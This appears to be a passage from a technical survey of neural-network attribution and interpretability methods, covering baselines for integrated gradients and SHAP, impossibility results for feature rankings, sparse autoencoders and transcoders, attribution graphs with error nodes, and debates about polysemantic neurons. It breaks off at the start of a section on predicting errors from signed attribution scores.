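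Unofficial Google Data Science recommends a neutral baseline, one the network scores near zero for the class, so that the attribution scores can describe the input alone. But an image can score near zero without being a sensible way to represent absence. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) observes that a standard baseline may have the same brightness as diseased tissue, which would hide the disease. For medical images, it proposes a counterfactual baseline, which is the same scan altered to remove the signs of disease.

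Using a blurred copy of a photograph as the baseline removes detail in an intuitive way, but it favours pixels that differ from their neighbours, since blurring hardly changes a uniform area. Sturmfels and colleagues also tried the image whose colours are as far as possible from the original's. Every pixel then differs from the baseline, but this baseline still contains a lot of information about the original, so it doesn't represent absence.

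An average input may be unlike any real one. In the "exclusive or" network described earlier, the average of the four possible inputs is (0.5, 0.5). The network outputs 1 there, but its average output over the four real inputs is 0.5. One way to avoid this problem is to use many real examples as baselines and average the resulting scores. SHAP typically does this, and expected gradients does it for integrated gradients. Even then, the straight line that integrated gradients follows from one person's scan to another's passes through blends that don't resemble any real person's anatomy.

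The choice of baseline has a large effect. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested integrated gradients on 500 photographs, using a measure where higher is better. The method scored 0.156 with a zero baseline, 0.272 with an average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy. A rival method, GIG, scored much higher than integrated gradients with the zero baseline (0.254) but lower with the blurred copy (0.288).

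Such comparisons are hard to interpret because the tests also have to choose a replacement for the pixels they remove. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ranked more than 15 attribution methods by how quickly an image's score fell as they replaced its top-rated pixels, and the ranking depended heavily on the replacement. They prove that the ranking can depend on the replacement even in a linear model. Gradient times input is among the best possible methods if the test sets pixels to zero, but the plain gradient is among the best if the test adds random noise between 0 and 1. This is because zeroing feature $i$ removes $w_i x_i$ from the output, while the noise adds $0.5\,w_i$ on average, whatever the value of $x_i$.

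Picard and colleagues also found that the replacements that removed the most information produced the images least like the training data. For most of the baselines they examined, the network confidently assigned a class even to an image made up entirely of the baseline. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes how this affects methods such as SHAP. Networks misclassify altered inputs that still contain the relevant features, so the scores partly measure the disruption caused by the replacement. Picard and colleagues' own baseline is an image optimised to leave the features in the network's second-to-last layer inactive. It improves the trade-off between removing information and resembling the training data but does not remove it.

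### When the baseline reverses a sign

The table gives scores for the dog-and-cat picture with whiskers against three baselines. The second baseline is the average picture from the earlier discussion of offsets, with activations of 1.5, 1.0, 0.2 and 1.0 in the table's order. The third is a picture of a long-haired cat, with activations of 2.5, 0.5, 0 and 3.0.

| Feature | Against zero | Against the average picture | Against the long-haired cat |
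|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | +1.6 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Ears | +0.9 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| Collar | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| Whiskers | −1.2 | −0.4 | +1.2 |
| Total | +1.8 | +0.6 | +1.9 |

Every column satisfies completeness. Fur supports "dog" in the first two columns and opposes it in the third, because this dog has less fur than that cat. Whiskers change from the only feature opposing "dog" to the one supporting it most, because the cat has twice as many. The network and the picture are the same throughout, but each column accounts for the difference between the log-odds of 1.8 and a separate baseline: zero, the log-odds of an average picture, or that cat's log-odds.

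A stand-in can also depend on the rest of the picture. Suppose pictures with the same ears, collar and whiskers have an average fur activation of 2.3. Replacing this picture's fur activation of 2.0 with values from those pictures raises the log-odds by 0.24 on average, so the fur's effect is 0.8 × (2.0 − 2.3) = −0.24. In this comparison, the fur counts slightly against "dog" because its activation is below the average for pictures with the same other features.

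### Breaking correlations or respecting them

The last example raises a dispute about features that vary together. SHAP averages the network's output over the features outside a set $S$, and there are two common ways to fill in those unknown features:

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\big], \qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big] .$$

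The marginal version draws values for the unknown features from the data regardless of the known features, while the conditional version draws them only from cases that match the known features.

Marginal sampling breaks correlations between features, so it can combine one patient's weight of 120 kilograms with another's body mass index (BMI) of 18, which would require a height of about 2.6 metres. The training data contained no such patient, so training did little to determine the network's output for one.

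Conditional sampling avoids these patients but can credit features that the network never uses. Take two features with an average of 0, the same spread and a correlation of 0.8. Both equal 1 in the current case, and the output is simply $x_2$. The marginal scores are 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. With conditional sampling, learning that $x_1 = 1$ raises the expected output from 0 to 0.8, because it raises the expected value of $x_2$. Learning $x_1$ after $x_2$ adds nothing. The score of $x_1$ is the average of 0.8 and 0, which is 0.4, and $x_2$ gets the remaining 0.6. A feature that the function ignores is guaranteed a marginal score of zero, but not a conditional score of zero.

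Some researchers want this indirect credit. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, mention redlining, in which a lender uses neighbourhood as a proxy for race. If a network used only neighbourhood as an input, race would get a marginal score of zero, whereas a conditional score could reveal the connection. But conditional scores require a separate model of how the features are related, and errors in that model affect the scores.

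The disagreement is greatest when two features are exact copies, like the twin fur detectors discussed earlier. Suppose $x_1$ always equals $x_2$, both average 0 over the data, and both are 1 in the current case. Three networks compute $x_1$, $x_2$ and $5x_1 - 4x_2$, respectively. They give the same output on every input that can occur.

| Network's output | Marginal scores | Conditional scores |
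|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| $x_2$ | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| $5x_1 - 4x_2$ | 5, −4 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The marginal scores correctly describe the three networks' different calculations, but the difference shows only on inputs that never occur. What the networks have in common is correctly described by the conditional scores, which would leave out the opposition of 4 in the third network.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither marginal nor conditional scores are better in general, using credit risk and biological discovery as examples that call for different choices. This seems right. An applicant who wants to change a lender's decision has to change an input the model uses. A biologist searching for the genes behind a disease may want related genes to receive credit, even if the model used only one of them. For finding faults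 in a network, *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) recommends marginal scores, because they show whether the network uses BMI or weight and are much simpler to estimate.

### What a complete score cannot tell about a change

Even with a fixed baseline, people often want to learn from a score what would happen if a feature changed, not just how the output is divided among the features. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's result. Their theorem shows that such conclusions are unreliable.

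Suppose someone wants to know whether the output rises or falls as one feature increases near its current value. They use a rule that turns the feature's attribution score into an answer, such as "positive means rising". The rule's specificity is its probability of being right about a rising network, and its sensitivity is its probability of being right about a falling one, each measured on the network where the rule does worst. For any complete and linear method, including SHAP and integrated gradients, and for any rule based on its scores,

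$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1 .$$

A coin toss that ignores the score already achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

The theorem requires two assumptions. First, the baseline must include values of the feature outside the range of changes being considered, as a black image or a sample of training data normally does. Second, the possible networks must include functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and continue piecewise linearly elsewhere, a condition that ReLU networks of moderate size meet. If we knew the network was linear, the theorem would not apply, and the scores would show the direction correctly.

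Three functions of one feature are enough to see why the theorem holds. The input is 1 and the baseline is 0.

| Function | Near the input | Score |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | rises | 1 |
| $3x$ up to 0.5, then $2-x$ | falls | 1 |
| $1+x$ up to 0.5, then $2-x$ | falls | 0 |

With one feature, completeness means the score equals the output at 1 minus the output at 0. The first two functions have the same score but move in opposite directions near the input. The last two are identical from 0.5 upwards but have different scores. We can combine any local behaviour with any score by bending the function somewhere between the baseline and the input. Linearity extends this to networks with more inputs, because a network may depend on only one of them.

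The plain gradient is not complete, but it answers the question correctly for small enough changes. For larger changes it can fail too, as the saturated example showed.

This result describes the worst case, and training might avoid such functions in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output rose and whether it was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted these outcomes about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images. The image results are less informative because each feature was a single pixel.

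Like the logical objection to SHAP, the theorem counts against a common use of the scores, not against the way they divide the output.

The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to state the question precisely and put it to the network directly. Suppose the question is whether moving a feature by up to $\delta$ can change the output by at least $\varepsilon$, and the output never changes faster than $L$ per unit of the feature. A change of that size must then extend over a stretch of values, so random trials will eventually hit it. With $n$ trials, the probability of detecting it is at least

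$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n ,$$

and there are no false alarms. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, five trials detect the change with a probability of 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. Testing ten pixels of a watermark for the same effect takes roughly 20,000 runs to reach 90%. That is feasible for a small network, but the method needs a limit on the slope, which is seldom known for a large one.

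### Equally good models that rank features differently

Direct queries settle what one network does. Another network, trained on the same data and equally accurate, may do something else. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of features can have all three of the following properties when such networks disagree:

- **Faithful:** whenever a model gives one feature a higher importance than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
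- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair. (This has nothing to do with completeness in the sense of scores adding up.)

To prove this, suppose one model relies more on income and an equally good one relies more on the ratio of debt to income. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say income above the debt ratio. Because the ranking is stable, it also ranks income above the debt ratio for the second model. But that model relies more on the debt ratio, so the ranking is not faithful to it. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies each logical step.

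The proof assumes only that two models order a pair of features differently, and correlation explains why such models are easy to find. If two features play interchangeable roles in the data, swapping them inside a network produces an equally accurate network with the opposite ranking. The features need not be exact copies. For two features with an average of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$, moving a weight of $t$ from one to the other changes the output by $t(x_1 - x_2)$, whose average square is $2t^2(1-\rho)$. For a weight of 0.5, the average square is 0.5 when the features are uncorrelated and only 0.01 when their correlation is 0.98. When the correlation is this high, different divisions of the weight give nearly the same outputs, so training doesn't strongly favor any of them and the random starting point may determine which one results.

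Conditional scores narrow the gap between the two features, but the feature the network reads still scores higher. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, $x_1$ scored 0.4 and $x_2$ scored 0.6 for the network that reads only $x_2$. For a network that reads only $x_1$, the two scores would swap.

The theorem allows a ranking to be faithful and complete for one particular network. An exact method applied to that same network will give the same ranking every time. But the ranking may differ if a company retrains its model or an auditor trains a second copy.

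Caraker and colleagues measured the instability using medical records of breast tumours with 30 features, which form 435 pairs. A pair's flip rate is how often its two features change order between models, and a rate of 50% means the order is random. They counted a pair as unstable if its flip rate was above 10%. Among 20 small neural networks with different random starting points, 380 pairs were unstable. SHAP's sampling noise accounts for little of this, because recalculating the scores 20 times for a single network made only 47 pairs unstable.

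In models built from many decision trees, 162 pairs of features were unstable. The largest perimeter and largest area of the cell nuclei had a correlation of 0.98 and a flip rate of 48%. But these models also had different test cases, and with a fixed set of test cases the number of unstable pairs fell to 102. Correlation alone does not make a pair unstable. In a set of 32,581 loans, three pairs of features were correlated but none was unstable, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important.

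These rankings use the average size of each feature's score over many cases. Caraker and colleagues argue that explanations of single cases are, on average, at least as unstable as the rankings, but they assume that averaging leaves the gap between two features unchanged. That assumption can fail when one feature clearly dominates in half of the cases and the other in the rest. The explanation of each case may then be stable even though the two features nearly tie in the overall ranking.

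Their simulation of loan decisions gives more direct evidence about single cases. They trained 25 tree-based models on applications with five related income features, such as salary and bonus. The main reason for refusal varied between models for 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants. Lenders in the United States must tell applicants the principal reasons for a refusal, so a random seed could change the reasons a lender gives.

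### Averaging over models

Caraker and colleagues propose training many models, averaging the size of each feature's SHAP scores across them, and reporting a tie when the difference between two features is not statistically significant. This method gives up completeness as they define it. If the models are independent, the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of models. On simulated data with correlations of 0.5 to 0.9, averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate within groups of correlated features from 16–19% to 3–4%.

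Closely matched features require averaging over far more models. For the perimeter and area of the nuclei, the flip rate was still 30% with 25 models. It was zero with 50, but the experiment had only 50 models, so there was only one average to calculate. Caraker and colleagues' formula puts the number needed at about 120.

Averaging also changes what is being explained. An applicant refused by one network wants to know what that network did, and the average over 25 others may not describe it. If the network relied on salary and hardly used the bonus, reporting a tie would misdescribe its decision, even though the data can't establish which of the two matters more. A tie is the better answer for a scientist who wants to know which measurements matter for a disease, because a ranking that changes with the random seed isn't evidence about the disease.

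Averaging the sizes of scores also loses their signs, so the average shows how much a feature mattered but not whether it supported or opposed the answer. This affects the group totals that Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting for correlated features. In the example of the exact copies, the signed marginal scores add up to 1 for all three networks, so the group's total is stable even though how it is divided among the features varies. The sizes of those scores add up to 1 for the first two networks and to 9 for the third.

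## Which internal features are counted

Even with the same network and baseline, the amount of support for a decision can depend on which internal features someone counts. In the first dog picture, merging ears and whiskers into a "head" feature lowered both support and opposition. Choosing features is harder in a large network because its neurons often don't correspond to the patterns people want to count.

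Suppose the network represents the fur and whiskers in that picture as patterns across two neurons, while ears and collar still have one neuron each. Neuron A's activation is the amount of fur plus the amount of whiskers, 2.0 + 1.5 = 3.5. Neuron B's activation is the amount of whiskers alone, 1.5. The weights for "dog" minus "cat" are +0.8 for neuron A and −1.6 for neuron B.

| Units counted | Attribution scores | Support | Opposition | Net score |
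|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | A +2.8, B −2.4, ears +0.9, collar +0.5 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Patterns | Fur +1.6, whiskers −1.2, ears +0.9, collar +0.5 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Whiskers raise the log-odds by 1.2 through neuron A and lower them by 2.4 through neuron B. Counting neurons includes both effects, while counting patterns includes only their net effect. Each count correctly predicts the result of a different intervention. Setting neuron A to zero lowers the log-odds by 2.8, while removing only fur's contribution to neuron A lowers them by 1.6.

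### Why one neuron can respond to unrelated things

One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. When a polysemantic neuron supports an answer, we cannot tell from its score alone which of the things it responds to was in the input.

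According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4's short explanations of the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2 captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 of them, or 1.7%.

The usual explanation is superposition. A network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it gives each concept a direction, meaning a combination of activations across many neurons. Two activations that can be positive or negative can represent three concepts if the concepts' directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first concept is present, with a strength of 1, measuring along each of the other two directions gives −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero. When two concepts are present, each with a strength of 1, measuring along either of their directions gives 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement therefore works well as long as few concepts occur at once.

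### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the mixed concepts. It takes the vector $x$ of a model's activations at one layer, computes an activation $a_i$ for each feature in a large dictionary, and rebuilds the vector from the active features:

$$a_i = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i a_i d_i + c .$$

Here $e_i$ is the direction that detects feature $i$, $d_i$ is the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction, and $b_i$ and $c$ are constants. Training reduces the reconstruction error $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$ and penalises having many active features. Nobody specifies what the features should mean, so people or language models label them after training by looking at texts that activate them.

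An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network but not the computation between that point and the next. Much of that computation happens in the MLP, the part of each transformer layer that processes every token separately. A learned feature usually affects many MLP neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so the feature's effect on later features is hard to calculate. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the MLP's computation with learned features that predict the MLP's output from its input.

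Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features takes its input at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'} ,$$

where $\hat{y}^{\,\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell'}$ contains the feature activations at layer $\ell'$, and $W^{\ell' \to \ell}$ contains the weights from one to the other. The largest version for a research model with 18 layers had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active for each token. Its reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, a transcoder with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%.

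The type of transcoder affects which features appear. When the 18-layer model completed "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features at the first layer. This simplifies the explanation, but if the model strengthens the concept step by step, the merged version misdescribes the mechanism.

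Larger dictionaries tend to divide concepts more finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Each "say 'during'" feature covered only some contexts, and the features became more specific as the dictionary grew. A feature's score therefore depends partly on the dictionary's size. To reduce this problem, researchers often treat features with similar roles as one feature, called a supernode, and add up their scores.

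### From a prompt to an attribution graph

An attribution graph uses these features to trace how a model reached one answer. Ameisen and colleagues build it in five steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. Replace every MLP with the transcoder's features. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's, add the difference back as a constant, called an error node.
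3. Freeze the attention weights and the scaling factors in the normalisation layers at their recorded values.
4. Calculate an edge from each token, active feature and error node to every later feature and to the logits of the likeliest next words.
5. Remove the nodes and edges with the least influence on the answer.

After the third step, the researchers have a local replacement model. Its output is identical to the original model's on this prompt, because the error nodes make up for everything the transcoder gets wrong. The only nonlinear functions left are those of the features themselves, so the effect of one feature on the next feature's input is a simple product:

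$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t} .$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature. Its effective weight, $w_{s\to t}$, is the amount that one unit of this activation adds to the target's input along all direct routes, including those through frozen attention. Routes through other features appear as separate edges.

If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4.0 and an effective weight of 0.5 on a "say Austin" feature, the edge between them is +2.0. With another +1.0 from a "say a capital" feature and −0.5 from an error node, the total input to "say Austin" is 2.5. The same arithmetic as in the dog-and-cat layer applies at every feature in the network.

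Pruning ignores signs. It divides the size of each edge by the total size of all edges into the same target, so the three sources above get 57%, 29% and 14%. If $N$ is the matrix of these fractions, the influence of one node on another along paths of every length is

$$N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I-N)^{-1} - I ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The error node gets 14% of the influence on "say Austin" even though it lowered that feature's input, so influence is not a measure of support. By default, the method keeps the nodes that account for 80% of the influence on the answer, which cuts the number of nodes about tenfold. On one prompt about an acronym, this left 55 nodes.

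Freezing attention makes the edges easy to calculate, but it also hides why the model moved information from one token to another. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph linked the answer "B" to a feature on the correct option, but it didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because that step happened in the attention weights.

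A standard graph also leaves out inactive features, even when their inactivity helps to explain the decision. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when a question is about someone well known, which is part of why the model answers.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used the method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin.

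The graph contained both a shortcut and the two-step route, in which "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and "capital" features activated "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features together activated "say Austin" features, which raised the logit for "Austin".

To test this, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited one group of features at a time in the original model, setting its activations to a negative multiple of their original values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" led the model to complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

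They also replaced the Texas features with California features, found using the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The model then answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce the capital of California.

The tests are weaker evidence for the sizes of the scores. An edge predicts what happens if a feature goes to zero, but Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative activations to change the output noticeably. They suspect the features capture only part of each mechanism. Some effects on intermediate features also follow automatically from how the intervention works, so Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's answer the most important evidence.

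In a broader test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues set each feature to zero and measured the change in later features. The rank correlation between the graph's influence scores and the sizes of these changes was 0.72. But when they disturbed both the local replacement model and the original model, the differences between the two models' responses grew considerably over several layers. The graph's scores are therefore more trustworthy for influence on nearby features than for a long chain of effects ending in the answer.

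The Dallas prompt was also one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### The case for counting neurons

Learned features are useful only if they explain the model better than its own neurons do. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this on subject-verb agreement. For example, Llama 3.1 8B should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is".

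They ranked neurons or autoencoder features by attribution score and kept the highest-ranked ones, which they called a circuit. They set all the others to their average activations and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})} .$$

Here $m$ is the average logit of the correct verb minus that of the incorrect one, and "nothing" means that every unit is set to its average activation. If $m$ is 4.0 for the whole model, 3.6 for the circuit alone and 0 for the fully ablated model, faithfulness is 0.9. Arora and colleagues also checked that ablating only the circuit removed the logit difference.

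About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, and autoencoder features had no advantage in circuit size. Autoencoders had done better in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the MLP's outputs, which mix the activations of many neurons. Counting the neurons' activations before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Replacing integrated gradients with RelP, the method of constant multipliers described earlier, eliminated the remaining difference in size between neuron and autoencoder circuits.

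Neurons are part of the model itself, so using them requires no extra training and leaves no reconstruction error. Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas task in a version of Llama 3.1 8B and found small groups of neurons for steps such as going from a city to its state. Steering these groups changed the model's answer, so the two-step route is not merely a product of Anthropic's transcoders.

However, a small circuit isn't necessarily one that people can understand. When Ameisen and colleagues had language models assess how interpretable different units were, transcoder features did much better than neurons, even when the researchers counted only strong neuron activations. Grouping neurons may make them easier to interpret. In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues grouped neurons with similar inputs and effects, then used language models to describe each group. For eight groups in the Dallas task,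 they measured how well a description predicted the group's effects on possible next words. The average correlation was 0.81 for the automatic descriptions and 0.65 for human ones.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, argued that most neurons had clear meanings all along. The cat-and-car neuron, for instance, detects V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata attributes much of the remaining mixing of meanings to neurons that take on related meanings during training. One first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself".

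In a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation) had one main function and about 7% had two related ones. In GPT-2 XL, about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning, compared with a 2023 figure of 1.7%. But the blogger thezvi cautions in *I Can See Everything* that the old and new percentages do not measure the same thing.

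IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose. His objection matters for measuring support because, if the neuron detects V shapes, its score can show that a V shape counted towards "cat", but not what distinguished the cat from a car. That information must come from other neurons, so a clear label for each neuron doesn't by itself explain the decision.

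### Features at the edge of selection

Many sparse autoencoders use a rule called TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring features and sets the rest to zero. For example, public autoencoders for Pythia-70M keep 16 of 32,768 features for each token. Li (2026) shows in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* that this rule causes large errors in attribution graphs.

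Suppose the rule keeps two features, and the three highest scores are 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. An intervention at an earlier layer lowers the second score by 0.2. The third feature now ranks above the second, so its activation jumps from 0 to 2.9 and the second feature's drops from 3.0 to 0. An ordinary graph predicts instead that the second feature's activation will fall to 2.8 and that the third's will stay at 0.

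In five public pairs of autoencoders, each covering two neighbouring layers, setting one feature to zero changed the set of features that the next layer kept 74% to 89% of the time. When the set changed, the features that entered or left it accounted for most of the change in activations.

Li's alternative, the margin graph, predicts every feature's new score and then reapplies the TopK rule. On the main Pythia-70M pair, it reduced the median error in the predicted change from 0.739 to 0.121. An exact prediction has an error of 0, and predicting no change has an error of 1.

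When Li put the more accurate graph's predicted activations back into the model, they predicted the change in its subject-verb agreement less accurately than the ordinary graph's did. The features that entered or left represented a larger change than actually took place in the model. Some of the apparent gain or loss of support therefore comes from the autoencoder's selection rule rather than from the model.

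These results mostly concern small models and the TopK rule. In a pair of autoencoders that kept every positive score, features switching on or off accounted for only 5% of the change. Anthropic's transcoders instead use JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold. Activations can also jump at that threshold, but Li did not measure how often.

### Predictions and interventions in an image generator

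*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) compares attribution graphs with interventions in FLUX.1 schnell, a model that turns random noise into an image in four steps, guided by a text prompt. The model processes text and image in separate streams that exchange information through attention. Each graph explains the activation of one internal feature, such as "cat" in the image stream, rather than the whole image.

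The graphs showed a shift from text to image over the four steps. Averaged over 20 target features, the text stream's share of total edge size fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last. Text features should therefore matter mainly at the start. Suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat from 72.2% of pictures when done during the first two steps, and from none when done during the last two.

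The graphs also included negative edges, such as those from a text feature active on the word "dog" to "cat" features. Mazur and colleagues tested this text feature's role on 36 pictures with dog prompts. Annotators judged the results without knowing which intervention had produced them.

| Intervention | Pictures in which a cat appeared |
|---|---|
| Reverse the feature that opposes "cat" | 0% |
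| Suppress the "dog" features | 2.8% |
| Do both | 36.1% |

Testing either part alone would have suggested that the opposing feature hardly mattered. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the joint test used weaker interventions than the single tests did, but that makes its larger effect more striking.

The model often draws a red stop sign when asked for a white one. The graph for the "red" image feature showed positive edges from text features associated with stop signs and negative edges from features for "white". In a further test, Mazur and colleagues suppressed the red feature together with three others, varying how they chose the three. They tried this on eight prompts with 30 pictures each.

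| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Red feature and the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Red feature and the three that differ most from a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Red feature and the three most often active with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Red feature and three from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

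Using the graph to choose features was not significantly better at producing the right colour than choosing the features most often active together with the red feature. Its main advantage was that it destroyed fewer objects, but this depended on the prompt. With a blue strawberry, it destroyed the object in all 30 pictures.

In the colour tests, Mazur and colleagues multiplied the activations by −80, a far larger change than removing the features. Like the tests on Dallas, these experiments confirm that the features in the graph are relevant and that the direction shown for their effects is often right, but not that an edge of +2 has twice the effect of an edge of +1.

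### What error nodes hide

Error nodes make the attributions in a graph sum to the total, but nobody knows what they represent. In Mazur and colleagues' pruned graphs for image features, labelled and unlabelled features together accounted for 46% of the total to be explained by the edges, error nodes for 30%, and inputs for 12%. The rest was lost in pruning. In the graphs for text features, features accounted for 84%.

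The unexplained share also depends on the transcoder. For one prompt, which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues traced the influence on the answer back to its sources. With the cross-layer transcoder, 61% came from the words of the prompt and the rest from error nodes. When they used a separate transcoder for each layer instead, only 37% of the influence on the same answer came from the words.

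In some graphs, almost all the nodes are error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malicious software in a prompt full of scrambled capitals and misspellings, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

Even a small error node can hide a lot of support and opposition that mostly cancel out. Suppose a dictionary for the first dog picture has features for fur and the collar but none for ears or whiskers. The graph then contains +1.6, +0.5 and an error node of 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3. The total is still 1.8, but the graph shows support of 2.1 and opposition of at most 0.3, instead of 3.0 and 1.2.

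More generally, if the known features have support $S$ and opposition $O$ and the error node has a score of $\epsilon$, then

$$\text{net score} = S - O + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon = p - q ,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the support and opposition inside the error node. The graph gives $\epsilon$ but not $p$ or $q$. Adding the same amount to both leaves the graph unchanged, so there is no upper limit on the support it may have missed. An error score of zero doesn't help either, because $p$ and $q$ could be large and equal.

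This problem affects claims about individual features less than claims about totals. The Dallas experiments are good evidence that the "Texas" features supported "Austin", whatever the error nodes contain. But a claim that the answer had, say, three times as much support as opposition could be wrong by any amount. Anyone who reports such a total from a graph should call it the support from the identified features and give the error nodes' scores separately. Two answers with the same identified support aren't comparable if error nodes contribute much more to one of them.

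Counting neurons gives a total with no error nodes, but the total still includes unexplained support if nobody understands what some of the neurons respond to. It can also include cancellation between neurons that represent the same pattern, as with neurons A and B, which both represented whiskers.

Researchers seem unlikely to have a complete list of understandable features for large language models soon. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that even their successful case studies cover only a small part of what the model does. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described the Google DeepMind team's shift towards tasks that let researchers measure whether their methods help with safety problems in current models.

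## Whether a support value reveals wrong decisions

The network gives the two dog pictures the same probability of "dog", 0.858, although whiskers count against that answer in one picture and nothing counts against it in the other. If decisions with more opposition are wrong more often, users could use a support value to spot mistakes that they can't detect from the probability.

According to *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026), the highest softmax probability is still the standard score for predicting which of an image classifier's answers are wrong. It leaves out most of what the network has computed. In the vision transformer ViT-B/16, small changes in 767 of the 768 directions of the last layer's features have almost no effect on it. Yet methods that measure those features to detect unfamiliar inputs are consistently worse at predicting errors. They mostly measure how well the features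 separate the classes, which is information the network's last layer has already used.

Researchers often compare such scores by AUC (the AUROC described earlier), which here is the probability that a score ranks a random wrong decision as riskier than a random correct one.

### Conflict and the flip margin

Opoku and Banahene's method, Signed Evidence Flow, works with any set of signed attribution scores. If $S^+$ is the support for an answer and $S^-$ the opposition, the conflict is

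$$C = \frac{2\min(S^+, S^-)}{S^+ + S^-} .$$

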